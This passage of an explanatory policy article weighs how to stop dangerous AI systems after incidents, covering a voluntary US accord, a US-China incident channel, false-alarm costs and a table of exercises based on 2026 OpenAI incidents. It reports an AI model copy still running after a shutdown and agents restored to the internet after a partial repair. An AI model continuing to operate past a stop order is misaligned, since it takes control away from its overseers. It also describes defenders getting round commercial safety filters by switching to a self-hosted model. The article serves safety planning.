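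The American accord has no legal force, so a company that refused to stop a dangerous model would only be breaking a promise. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Besides the auditor, it covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board. The accord could still make stopping easier, since an auditor who knows about a problem may tell a board that has the power to act.

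Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on their dialogue in September, and the American side expected another exchange by November, according to Axios. If an AI system developed in one country attacked computers in the other, the country under attack could use the incident channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate, which might prevent it from retaliating over an accident. But a government can pass on only what its companies have told it. Given OpenAI's delays in the Medicare case, a government would have had nothing to pass on for almost three months.

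### The case against easy stopping

Quick stops also have drawbacks. One is that false alarms can cause needless pauses, and the harm these do depends largely on how quickly the system can restart. Suppose a developer receives 100 severe alerts a year, of which 95 are false, and its staff can dismiss 80 of those within half an hour. The 30-minute rule then causes 15 needless pauses. If each lasts four hours, the developer loses 60 hours a year, or 0.7 per cent of its running time. That is a small loss for a research project but might be too much for a system that runs an ambulance service.

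Stopping a system can also harm the people who depend on it, although a rehearsed fallback mode can reduce that harm. It can harm the people dealing with the emergency too. Hugging Face detected the July attack partly with AI, and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. A general shutdown of AI services during an attack could also cut defenders off from models they need, so a group should stop the dangerous activity as narrowly as it safely can.

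An attacker could also exploit the stop procedure. If a forged report is enough to halt the electricity system, a criminal could cause a blackout without breaking into it. The group can require proof of who sent a report, but checking that proof delays the response to a real emergency. It is probably better to check whether someone may order a stop than to restrict who may raise an alarm.

The hardest objection to stopping is that a company or country that stops easily may let a less careful rival take the lead and gain more influence over what happens next. This is a good reason to seek joint rules for long pauses in development. The objection is much weaker against short stops after an incident, because a few days rarely decide who leads. Continuing can also harm a company more than pausing, since a serious accident may lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a longer shutdown that the company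 doesn't control.

### What a joint exercise should test

A joint exercise can reveal problems that written procedures would miss, such as one team at OpenAI knowing something that another needed, or Services Australia reading its inbox once a day. The exercise should involve every organisation in the chain, including the system's host, and at least one outsider whom the system could harm.

| What to stage | What to measure | What went wrong in 2026 |
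|---|---|---|
| A warning sent to a public address on a Friday night | Time until someone who can order a stop reads it | Services Australia saw OpenAI's email after about 36 hours |
| Evidence split between two members | Time until they compare it | OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they made the connection |
| An unclear alert while one member is unreachable | Whether the others stop the system or wait for certainty | OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue on 27 June |
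| A real stop, carried out in mild weather | Whether every copy stops and clinics keep their supply | OpenAI found another version of its model still running on 29 July |
| A warning to outsiders, based on incomplete facts | Time until the right people receive it | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia |
| A request to restart after a partial repair | Whether anyone refuses, and on what grounds | OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day |

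The organisers should not tell the participants when the exercise will take place, although they need to warn hospitals and have staff ready to take over. Some exercises should be false alarms, so that members also practise restarting. The group should run at least one exercise without its most experienced people, because a real emergency may come while they are on holiday.

One successful exercise is little evidence that the chain works. A chain that fails four times in ten would pass three exercises in a row 22 per cent of the time (0.6³), but it would pass eight in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. At one every three months, eight exercises would take two years, and the group should start counting again whenever a member, a host or an important contact changes.
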